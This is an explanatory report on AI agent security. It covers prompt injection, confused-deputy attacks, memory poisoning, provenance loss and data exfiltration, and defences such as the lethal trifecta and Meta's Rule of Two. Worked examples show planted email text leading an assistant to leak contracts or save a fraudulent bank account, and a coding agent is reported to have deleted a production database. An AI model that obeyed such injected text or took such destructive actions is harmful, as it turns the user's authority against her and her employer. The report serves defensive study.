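# Recurring failure patterns in AI agent security and how they combine

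## How AI agents work and where they place trust

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop. It chooses actions, carries them out through other software and reads the results. Companies use agents to write code, search documents and handle mail. An attacker who misleads an agent can make it send messages or delete files, whereas the damage from misleading a chatbot is often limited to a bad answer unless a person acts on it. Agent security is the study of how agents come to act against the people they work for and how to prevent it.

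Security specialists have catalogued many threats to agents, such as tool misuse and memory poisoning. A few underlying failures recur across many of these threats, and serious attacks usually combine several of these failures. Both patterns result from how an agent is built and how much of what it reads comes from people who have no authority over it.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and writes that a loop of this kind lies at the heart of every agent. It has four steps:

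1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the context: standing instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, details of the working environment, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. The harness sends this text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured request such as one to list the files in a folder.
3. The harness runs the tool call, in some cases after asking the user for permission.
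4. The harness appends the tool's output to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions such as changing a file or sending an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, calls the interfaces where this happens the "action boundary": file access, command execution, network traffic and any write to persistent storage. It proposes putting security checks at that boundary and treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats third-party programs.

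The model is trusted so little because it receives standing instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens (the small units into which software cuts text), and nothing in the stream enforces a separation by source. A web browser that loads a script usually has an address showing where the script came from, but an agent that meets an instruction halfway down a document has no comparably reliable record. Harnesses do add labels. In Codex, each message in the initial prompt carries a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. But these labels only guide the model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got around explicit markings of this sort. Codex also files standing instructions from several sources, along with a description of the working directory, under the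 user's role, so "user" text is not always text that the user has just typed.

Tool output also stays in the model's context. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the old one, which saves computation. A document the agent read at the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, when the agent may be doing something more sensitive. When the context grows too long, the harness replaces it with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary that became the new input. A claim can end up in such a summary without its source.

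### Tools, memory, credentials and other agents

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or running code. Some tools come with the harness. Others come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The sandbox that Codex describes to its model limits file and network access, but it covers only Codex's own shell tool. Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits, and that a server can change its list of tools during a conversation.

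Memory is whatever the agent keeps for later use, such as notes, saved preferences and documents in a searchable store. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that tools use to access other systems. They often belong to the user or the employer. A mail server, for example, then handles the agent's request as it would handle one from the credentials' owner.

Agents also hand work to one another. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, describes several arrangements. A supervising agent may divide a task among workers, a pipeline may pass each agent's output to the next, or peers may debate until they agree. Each arrangement transfers authority along with the work, and the review warns that a long chain of delegation can obscure who originally authorised an action.

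### An office assistant and its trust boundaries

An ordinary AI office assistant might work for one employee. It reads her mailbox and a shared drive, which it reaches through an MCP server, and it can send email from her account. It keeps a file of notes between sessions and exchanges requests with a similar assistant that belongs to a colleague. Each morning she asks it to summarise new mail and draft replies.

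A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights and therefore need to be checked. Baek and colleagues place the main ones where an agent interacts with people, other agents, tools or services, and the surrounding environment. The office assistant has seven trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why it needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to assistant | The text and attachments of incoming mail | Anyone who knows the address can write to it |
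| Shared drive to assistant | Documents, comments, file names | Colleagues and guests can edit them, and some files began as attachments from outside |
| MCP server to assistant | Tool descriptions and tool results | Whoever runs the server controls both and can change them |
| Notes file to a later session | Saved facts and preferences | A note may repeat what an outsider wrote |
| Colleague's assistant to this one | Requests and answers | The other assistant may be passing on text from somewhere else |
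| Assistant to outgoing mail | Company information under the employee's name | Once a message has left the company, she cannot count on getting it back |
| Employee to assistant | Requests and approvals | She approves a short description of an action, which may omit part of its effect |

Untrusted content is any text, image or file that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. That covers nearly everything the assistant reads, including most of the shared drive. The employee would not think of her colleagues' documents as untrusted, and for ordinary purposes she doesn't need to.

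### OWASP's ten threat categories

The best-known catalogue of threats to agents comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose "Top 10" lists security teams have long used as a baseline. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the edition for agents in December 2025. The descriptions below condense those in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* and the coding rules in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a collection of public reports about agent failures.

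- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: planted instructions or content redirect the agent's goals or plans.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its permissions.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: someone exploits credentials, roles or access that the agent has inherited.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a third-party tool, plugin, model or update is hostile or compromised.
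- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: code runs where no code should have run, or escapes its isolation.
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: corrupted stored material distorts the agent's later reasoning and actions.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, intercepts, alters or replays messages between agents.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one fault spreads across agents, tools and workflows.
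- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a person relies too heavily on an agent's output and takes or approves a harmful action.
- ASI10, Rogue Agents: an agent drifts from its purpose, or an attacker compromises it, and it acts harmfully outside its intended scope.

According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to its list of ten categories. The list reflects expert judgement about what matters, informed by cases, and some categories are better supported by evidence than others. The announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues names a specific case for six of the ten, but none for privilege abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust.

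### From categories to failure patterns

A threat category is a heading in a catalogue such as OWASP's, while a failure pattern is a mechanism of failure that recurs under several headings. OWASP's headings sort threats by different criteria: the part an attacker corrupts (memory), the route by which a bad component arrives (the supply chain), and the spread of the damage (cascading failures). A team can use these headings as a checklist of threats to cover, but they are less helpful for working out how an attack succeeded.

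*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of the OWASP list, describes an assistant that tells a finance operator a supplier payment has passed its policy checks. A poisoned memory entry had influenced the checks, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. The slides file this under ASI09 because a person trusted the agent too much, but the fraud also depended on memory poisoning, which ASI06 covers. Incidents that fit more than one category are common. Of the 451 incident records to which Kumar and colleagues assigned OWASP codes, 350 have more than one. Rules assigned some of those codes automatically, so the figure reflects overlap between the categories more than it reflects how attackers behave.

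Microsoft observes that many of the ten risks appear when an agent can treat untrusted content as instructions, chain tools together, act with delegated identity and keep going across sessions. This comes close to naming the underlying mechanisms, but there is no agreed list of them. This report groups them into the following seven.

1. Indirect prompt injection: the agent follows instructions that someone placed in content it reads, as if the user had given them. A stranger's email contains a request addressed to the office assistant, and the assistant, which had only to summarise the inbox, starts searching the drive for contracts.
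2. Confused deputy: someone who lacks a privilege induces a program that has it to use it for them. The stranger cannot open the shared drive. The assistant can, and it attaches a contract to its reply.
3. Provenance loss: the record of who wrote a piece of text disappears, and the system later treats the text as more trusted than it was. The assistant saves a summary of a supplier's email to the drive, where the supplier's claim about a new bank account now looks like the company's own information.
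4. State poisoning: untrusted content enters memory, files or settings and influences later sessions. An email leads the assistant to note a "preference" for copying an outside address on invoices, and it keeps doing so after the employee has deleted the email.
5. Transitive trust: an agent accepts a request, tool or component because another trusted party passed it on. The colleague's assistant asks for a salary file, having picked up the request from a web page, and the office assistant complies because the message came from inside the company.
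6. Unsafe composition: actions that are each permitted produce a forbidden result together. The assistant may read the price list and may write to customers. When it answers a customer's question thoroughly, it discloses another customer's discount.
7. Approval mismatch: what a person approved differs from what the agent's action does. The employee allows the assistant to "send the meeting summary to the project list" without seeing that the list includes an outside contractor.

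These patterns overlap and could reasonably be divided differently. Attackers often use indirect prompt injection to confuse the deputy. Such injection also resembles provenance loss within a single context, because the model gives a stranger's sentence the same authority as the user's. Separating the patterns is useful because they call for different defences. A better-trained model might ignore the stranger's request. Removing the assistant's access to the contracts would limit the harm even if the model obeyed. Recording who wrote each piece of saved text would do neither, but it would help with the supplier's bank account.

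These failures can also form an attack chain, a sequence in which each failure makes the next one possible. Suppose the supplier's email is a fraud. Text in it leads the assistant to save the new account number as a note, without recording where the number came from. The following week, the assistant prepares a payment request from its notes, and the employee approves a message that looks routine. This chain combines injection, state poisoning, provenance loss and approval mismatch. Real attacks also combine failures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* checks eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code against five long-standing security principles, and each attack breaks at least two.

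Unsafe composition and approval mismatch can both occur without an attacker. They can result from an honest request and a poorly defined permission, as in the discount and contractor examples above.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show that a failure is possible under stated assumptions, but not how often it happens. For example, it can show that two permissions that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Catalogues and literature reviews record the failures specialists have thought of, including some that no one has tested. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies with public code or data and found that the evidence concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. Long-running tasks and complex groups of agents received less attention.

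Experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker's goal is reached under the study's conditions. This rate can be used to compare models or defences within one study, but it does not apply to an office with different tools, permissions and attackers. Attacks that researchers demonstrate on products in use are closer to practice because the product's real safeguards are in place, but they may not have harmed anyone. People commonly use the word "incident" both for these demonstrations and for failures that involve no attacker. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, and Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer. A month later, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database with no attacker involved.

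Of the 487 records in the registry, 285 came from researchers' demonstrations or from vulnerabilities reported to vendors, and 5 of those involved realised harm. The other 202 cover attacks seen in the wild and failures without an adversary, and 179 of those involved realised harm. Incident collections can therefore show that a mechanism has caused damage outside a laboratory, but they cannot supply a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble and controls that work are seldom reported. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Field measurements, such as scans of web pages for planted instructions, can count attempts, though an attempt may never reach an agent that would obey it.

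Tests of defences give the most direct evidence of how the patterns combine. If an attack needs several failures in sequence, removing one of them should stop it, and an experimenter can check whether it does. The results depend heavily on the attacker used in the test. A filter that blocks a fixed set of old attacks may fail against someone who knows about the filter and has time to work around it.

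## How outside text comes to use an agent's privileges

The first three of the seven patterns (indirect prompt injection, the confused deputy and provenance loss) together explain how a stranger's email can lead an agent to take an action that the stranger has no right to perform.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Security specialists first understood prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection. In a SQL injection attack, a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language used to query databases, into a web form. The site's program pastes the fragment into a command, and the database runs it. Prompt injection looks like the same mistake. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in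 a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and values to the database separately, in a "parameterised query", so that the database never runs a value as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions, mark outside text as data or screen it for suspicious content. These measures make attacks harder, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be.

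In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with SQL injection, script injection and operating system command injection. They attribute all four to much the same root cause, a lack of separation between code and data. But SQL injection mostly affects the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to use. The outcome of prompt injection also varies between attempts, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. Brodt and colleagues consider script injection more similar to prompt injection because it also runs inside an application and can do wide damage.

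Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted text. Their theorem covers systems in which both kinds of text share one stream and only the text's content and the model's own computation determine what counts as an instruction. For any such system, they claim, there is some text an attacker could write that the model has a nonzero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. An attacker can write anything a trusted party can, including the labels that mark text as coming from the system, and can therefore imitate whatever features the model has learned to associate with trusted text.

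This result is limited because the proof is only a sketch and "above zero" could mean one attempt in two or one in a billion. Bhattarai and Vu rule out a guarantee against attacks, but they acknowledge that training can reduce attacks in practice and that not every deployment will be compromised.

In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) make a simpler argument that does not depend on fooling the model. Suppose the model receives the same text twice, written once by a manager who has the right to order an action and once by an attacker who does not. A deterministic defence that uses only the text must make the same decision both times, so it either lets the attacker's action through or blocks the manager's. Even a perfect reader would do no better, because the text does not establish who wrote it. That information has to come from software outside the model.

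### Hardy's confused deputy

The confused deputy problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file to receive his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

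Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write. Checking for forbidden file names would not have been enough, since the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had good reason to write there. The company then let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply one for his output file, and he had none for the billing file.

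The office assistant is in the compiler's position. It holds the employee's authority and works on text from strangers, and when it opens a contract, its request to the shared drive does not show whose wishes it is carrying out. One difference is that Hardy's customer put a file name where the compiler expected one, whereas an agent can come across a request anywhere in what it reads. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds that the uncertainty with an agent is about what the user intended, rather than which party the deputy is serving, as in the traditional case. The assistant may therefore take a stranger's request to be part of the employee's task.

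Capabilities would not fully solve the problem. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) defines when a program is free of such attacks and proves, for a small formal language, that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. Capabilities can stop an attacker who has to designate the target explicitly, as Hardy's customer did, but not always one who influences which of the deputy's own resources it uses. A stranger who asks the assistant for "the latest contract" does something similar, because he supplies no reference and the assistant finds the file itself. The paper also shows that tracking the origin of data, including its influence on the program's choices, does prevent these attacks. Protection against the second pattern therefore depends on avoiding the third.

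### The authority gap

The authority gap is the set of actions that an agent is permitted to take but the author of the text it follows is not. If P(x) is the set of actions x is permitted to take, the gap is P(agent) minus P(author). The table below shows this gap for the office assistant and a stranger who sends it an email.

| Action | Stranger | Assistant | In the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a message in the employee's inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
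| Read a contract on the shared drive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail from the employee's account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add a line to the assistant's notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send a request to the colleague's assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Release money from the company's bank account | No | No | No |

Suppose the stranger's email asks for the company's contract with a rival supplier. The assistant reads the email while preparing the morning summary, and the model requests a search of the shared drive. The drive checks the employee's credentials, which the assistant uses, and returns the contract. The model then requests a reply with the contract attached, and the mail server checks the same credentials and sends it. Both checks worked as designed, but they tested only the assistant's permissions, not the stranger's. Whenever a permission check covers only the agent, anyone whose text the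 model can be led to follow can trigger every action in the gap.

How much authority someone gains by injecting an instruction depends on what they could already do. A colleague who comments on a shared document can already read the contract, so he would gain access to the employee's mailbox and outgoing mail but not to the drive, which he already has. If his comment leads the assistant to delete a folder he could have deleted himself, he has injected an instruction without gaining any authority. Sorting people into "trusted" and "untrusted" misses this, because the same person may be entitled to one action and not to another.

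In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three common tools for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer limit which tools or actions an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the agent should be using the particular values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payment. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain's normal process carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic presents this as a design gap, not a newly discovered vulnerability, and developers can add the missing check.

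One way to close the gap is to lower the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. David C credits this rule to a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt formally define a version of it, in which an action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacks permission for it. The system blocks such actions, so each new influence can shrink the list of allowed actions but never extend it. In their example, Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event. If only Ava has influenced the agent, the event goes ahead. If the agent has also read a document by an outsider who lacks permission to create the event, the system blocks the event without needing to detect an attack.

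The rule's drawback is that it also blocks the event when the outsider's document is harmless. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest having the agent create the event before it opens the document. That helps only when the action doesn't depend on the document. Their proof also excludes messages, which they treat as disclosures under separate rules, so it would cover the assistant's calendar but not the email that carries the contract out of the company.

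Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the missing information as a second graph. The first graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the second records where content came from and where it can go. They argue that the system should check both whenever the agent calls a tool. In the contract example, the drive and the mail server had only a small part of the first graph and none of the second.

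### Three meanings of "privilege escalation"

The literature uses "privilege escalation" for different events, and results about one may not apply to another.

In its most familiar sense, privilege escalation means gaining new access rights. For example, an ordinary user becomes an administrator, or an agent changes its own settings to access a folder its owner had blocked.

In a second sense, the agent uses its existing rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Nobody's permissions change, and the contract theft above is an example. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use the term this way, and Rajani and colleagues class confused deputy attacks as privilege escalation. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, uses almost the same definition, but one of its examples is an attacker who goes from supplying text to running code on the host computer, which can involve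 gaining new access as well as misusing existing access.

Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do something it has been trained or given standing instructions to refuse. The "privilege" is the model's willingness to act. They note that an attacker can skip this stage if the model would ordinarily perform the requested action. The office assistant sends attachments every day, so the stranger may have no refusal to overcome. Tests of whether a model resists jailbreaks therefore provide little evidence about the authority gap.

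### Provenance loss and the integrity rule

A system can check the author's permissions only if it knows who the author is. Under an integrity rule that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt trace to Biba's work on computer security, an output is no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. If the assistant combines the employee's request with a supplier's email, the summary deserves only as much trust as the email, however carefully the model wrote it.

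Buckley and Schroeder de Witt record authors' names instead of a single trust level. A document's recorded authors must include everyone who wrote something that went into it. In their example of what happens otherwise, Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document, and the system lists only Ava as the author. An agent that later acts on the document passes the permission check, because the check uses Ava's name and not the attacker's. Ava may have done nothing unusual, since people copy text between documents all the time.

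Agents can give outside text the user's authority through routine operations such as summarising. Before asking the model for a summary, some harnesses join the conversation into a single block of text, with written labels showing who said what. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports that a class of popular open-source coding agents does this without neutralising imitation labels in outside content. A web page can therefore contain a passage that appears to come from the user, and the summary may record it as the user's wish. Harnesses that keep each message in a separate field with a fixed role avoid this. The others could compare the summary with the user's real messages, which they still have.

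Storage causes a similar loss. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that condense what they have read into short memories. These can lose the suspicious wording and the source but keep the part that later triggers an action, as in the example of the supplier's bank account. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adds that a trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, or the attacker may manufacture corroboration for a claim. It proposes assigning trust by the channel through which information arrived and ignoring the wording, because the attacker controls it.

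When an agent delegates a task, it can pass on outside text unchanged but without its source. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "harness privilege escalation" for cases in which the harness passes low-trust text into a new model call under the user or system role. If the office assistant hands part of a stranger's email to a second agent as a task, the second agent receives it as a request from its user. It can follow the ranking of roles perfectly and still do what the stranger wants. Training the second model to follow the ranking more strictly would not help, and neither would checking the text for accuracy, because a true statement can also be given authority it should not have.

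An assistant that followed the integrity rule strictly and read outside mail every morning would soon have almost no notes that counted as trusted. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt report that the same conflict between security and usefulness arose in an earlier system that applied the rule to ordinary operating systems. Keeping authors' names reduces the problem, since a note based on a colleague's message can still support any action that the colleague is allowed to take. The problem remains, however, because many useful notes come from people with no rights in the company.

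### The dispute over the root cause

Researchers disagree about whether these failures have a single cause. Some think the root cause is the mixing of instructions and data, so most of the danger would be gone if an agent's model could tell the two apart perfectly. Others regard excess authority and missing enforcement outside the model as faults in their own right, and on this view much of the danger would remain even with such a model.

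Bhattarai and Vu argue that attacks through documents, shared memory and images have a single root: systems leave the model to infer which text is an instruction. They note that buffer overflows, SQL injection and malicious scripts on web pages also exploited systems that could treat data as commands, and that the solution in each case was to separate the two structurally. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly attributes prompt injection to a failure to maintain a stable hierarchy of authority. The office assistant example seems to support this view, since the assistant's access to the contracts would have done no harm that morning if the model had treated the stranger's email purely as something to summarise. Even *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for enforcement outside the model, calls the mixing of instructions and data a fundamental vulnerability.

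Hardy's compiler is the best evidence for the other view. The customer supplied a file name where one was expected, and the compiler treated it as a file name. The billing records were still lost, even though the compiler had not mixed instructions and data. Mellafe Zuvic adds that a harmful tool call can come from a model that someone tampered with before release, without any outside text being mistaken for an instruction. A check on the tool call would stop it whatever the cause.

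Perfect separation would not settle which instructions an agent should follow, either. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that says to bake at 350°F. An agent helping someone to cook should use this instruction, even though it comes from an outside source. A request in the same recipe to email all the user's data also comes from outside. The two instructions differ in whether the user has authorised them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly points out that tool descriptions and add-on skills work only if the agent follows instructions it did not have when the task began.

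The same paper reviews eleven attacks and finds that all of them broke the principle that information should flow only where policy allows. Its summary table lists six as also breaking least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. These findings show that several safeguards were missing, but not that the attacks would have worked against a model that could separate instructions from data.

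Other work falls between the two positions. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classify indirect prompt injection as a failure of reasoning and the confused deputy as a failure of action, but they also describe faulty reasoning as the root of later failures. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy, in which outside content gets the agent to act with the user's authority.

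The view that there are separate faults fits the cases better, because each fault can occur without the other. Hardy's compiler had excess authority without any mixing. In the recruiter's system, mixing lets a hidden sentence win a candidate an interview, even though the system has only the authority it needs to approve candidates. Limiting its authority to the candidate's would leave it unable to approve anyone, since candidates have no right to do so. But the single-root view explains why agents are so much easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, and why nobody has been able to repair the model itself. Bhattarai and Vu's design leaves the model as it is and enforces limits on actions and information flow outside the model, which their opponents also recommend.

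## Why permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result

Permission checks usually cover one action at a time. When the office assistant sent the company's contract to a stranger, the shared drive allowed it to read the file and the mail server allowed it to send the email, but no rule covered the combination.

In unsafe composition, the sixth pattern, permitted actions can together leak a secret or break a rule. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of attacks on web services through agents, points out that each call an agent makes may be an ordinary business operation while the sequence breaks a rule on eligibility, order or repetition. For example, a shop's agent might issue a valid refund and then issue it again. In one of the study's cases, an agent completed an attack by supplying steps that the user's request had left out. The study recommends checking such rules against the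 application's current state throughout a task.

Most of the practical advice on dangerous combinations began with a narrower problem, the theft of data.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the problem its best-known name in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

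- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out.

If an agent can read untrusted content, access private data, and communicate externally, an injected instruction can make it fetch private data and send it to an attacker. Removing any one of these capabilities stops this kind of theft, because the attacker then has no way to inject the instruction, no private data to steal, or no way to get the data out.

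Outward communication is easy to underestimate. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and any link the user might click. He also worries about the Model Context Protocol because it encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. A user who installs one tool for mail, another for files and a third for the web can assemble the trifecta even if no single supplier provided all three parts. Vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the way data was sent out, but they cannot do that for combinations their users put together. A single tool can also have all three parts, as GitHub's MCP server did when it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes that exposed it.

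### Counting the paths through an agent

The trifecta can be drawn as a graph with three columns: sources of untrusted content, secrets, and outlets through which data can leave. An attack path connects one item from each column.

Suppose a company gives an assistant nine tools. Four read untrusted content (incoming mail, web pages, calendar invitations and support tickets), three read secrets (contracts, customer records and salaries), and two send data out (outgoing mail and requests to outside websites). If any untrusted source can influence how the assistant uses any secret, and any secret can leave through either outlet, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 paths from untrusted content to a leak.

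| Change | Calculation | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 |
| Remove calendar invitations | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Remove salaries | 4 × 2 × 2 | 16 |
| Remove outgoing mail | 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 |
| Remove web pages and web requests | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |
| Remove both outlets | 4 × 3 × 0 | 0 |

Removing one of the two outlets halves the number of paths but does not halve the risk, because an attacker needs only one path and the easiest may be among the 12 that remain. The large gain in safety comes when no paths remain, which happens only when one column is empty.

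Whether the agent reads the secret or the hostile text first makes little difference. Tool output stays in the model's context, so an assistant that looks up a salary at nine and opens a hostile web page at ten still has the salary in its context. An attack path therefore exists whenever a single session includes a source of hostile text, a secret and a way to send data out, provided the hostile text arrives before the data leaves.

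With the outlet column empty, this assistant would have to read saved copies of web pages, because fetching a live page sends a request to an outside website. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT works similarly. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, explains that it limits outbound requests but does not keep injected instructions out of cached pages or uploaded files. He considers outlets by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful.

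The count can also be wrong if the list behind it is incomplete. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images stored on outside websites, and opening a message triggered a request that could carry data to an attacker. Someone drawing the graph for that product might well have left the inbox out of the outlet column, because sending messages to it looks harmless.

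### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft, and an attacker may prefer to delete files or change a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, widens two of the three properties to include such harm. It also borrows from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

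- **[A]** It can "process untrustworthy inputs", such as mail from strangers.
- **[B]** It can have "access to sensitive systems or private data". The trifecta mentioned only the data.
- **[C]** It can "change state or communicate externally". Changing state includes overwriting a file or making a booking.

Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context window, it should not act autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

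Meta's main example is an email assistant like the one in the office. A spam message contains instructions to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The designer can prevent this by letting the assistant process only mail from trustworthy senders, which removes A, or by cutting off its access to sensitive data, which removes B. The designer can also restrict C by letting the assistant send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

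These solutions are harder to apply than they look. A critic who annotated Meta's post, in notes also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, wonders how a designer can tell spam from private mail when both arrive in the same inbox. Meta also suggests filtering a coding agent's input by author. The critic doubts this would work because most code changes carry no signature proving who made them.

An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access but no access to internal systems. It then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. This switch has to be one-way because whatever the agent read on the internet is still in its context.

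Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of injection such as a misleading answer. It also acknowledges that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta says the rule supplements principles such as least privilege and does not replace them. It expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, including background tasks in which human approval would be disruptive.

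Many useful agents may have the same problem. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and take action, which requires all three properties. Companies then depend on human approval, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. Willison reports that in a study Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command inserted among routine requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative, but the result still suggests that human approval is a weak substitute for removing one of the three properties.

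### Three hard cases for the rule

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule but objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm without any private data. Suppose an agent that sees no private data reads suggestions from the public and updates a company's contact page. A planted instruction could make it replace the company's phone number with a fraudster's.

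Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system. An agent without B may change things only where the result does not matter to the user's security, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the contact page is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to use. A designer who asks only whether the agent can see secrets will approve the contact-page agent. The designer also has to ask what damage a change could do, and most of the effort then goes into deciding what counts as sensitive.

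**Stored content can return in a later session.** The rule applies within a session, and Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, but starting one doesn't clear the agent's notes. Suppose the office assistant reads outside mail on Monday and can write to its notes, but has no access to contracts or other sensitive systems. On Tuesday it reads no outside mail, but it opens its notes, reads contracts and sends messages. Monday's session has at most A and C, and Tuesday's appears to have only B and C. If a stranger's instruction entered the notes on Monday, the assistant could follow it on Tuesday, when it can both read contracts and send messages.

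The critic who annotated Meta's post asked whether "change state" in C includes the agent's own internal state. *Agents Rule of Two* guesses that it doesn't, but calls the question crucial for agents that keep persistent notes. McKerchar puts an injection that reaches memory at a more serious level than one confined to a session, because it survives restarts and takes effect each time the memory loads.

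The rule can handle this case if the notes are treated as untrustworthy input in Tuesday's session. The session then has all three properties and needs supervision. But the harness can treat the notes this way only if it recorded where they came from, so provenance loss would make the rule fail even if no one broke it. Another option is to stop the assistant from writing notes once it has read outside mail, but it would then forget much of what it is supposed to remember.

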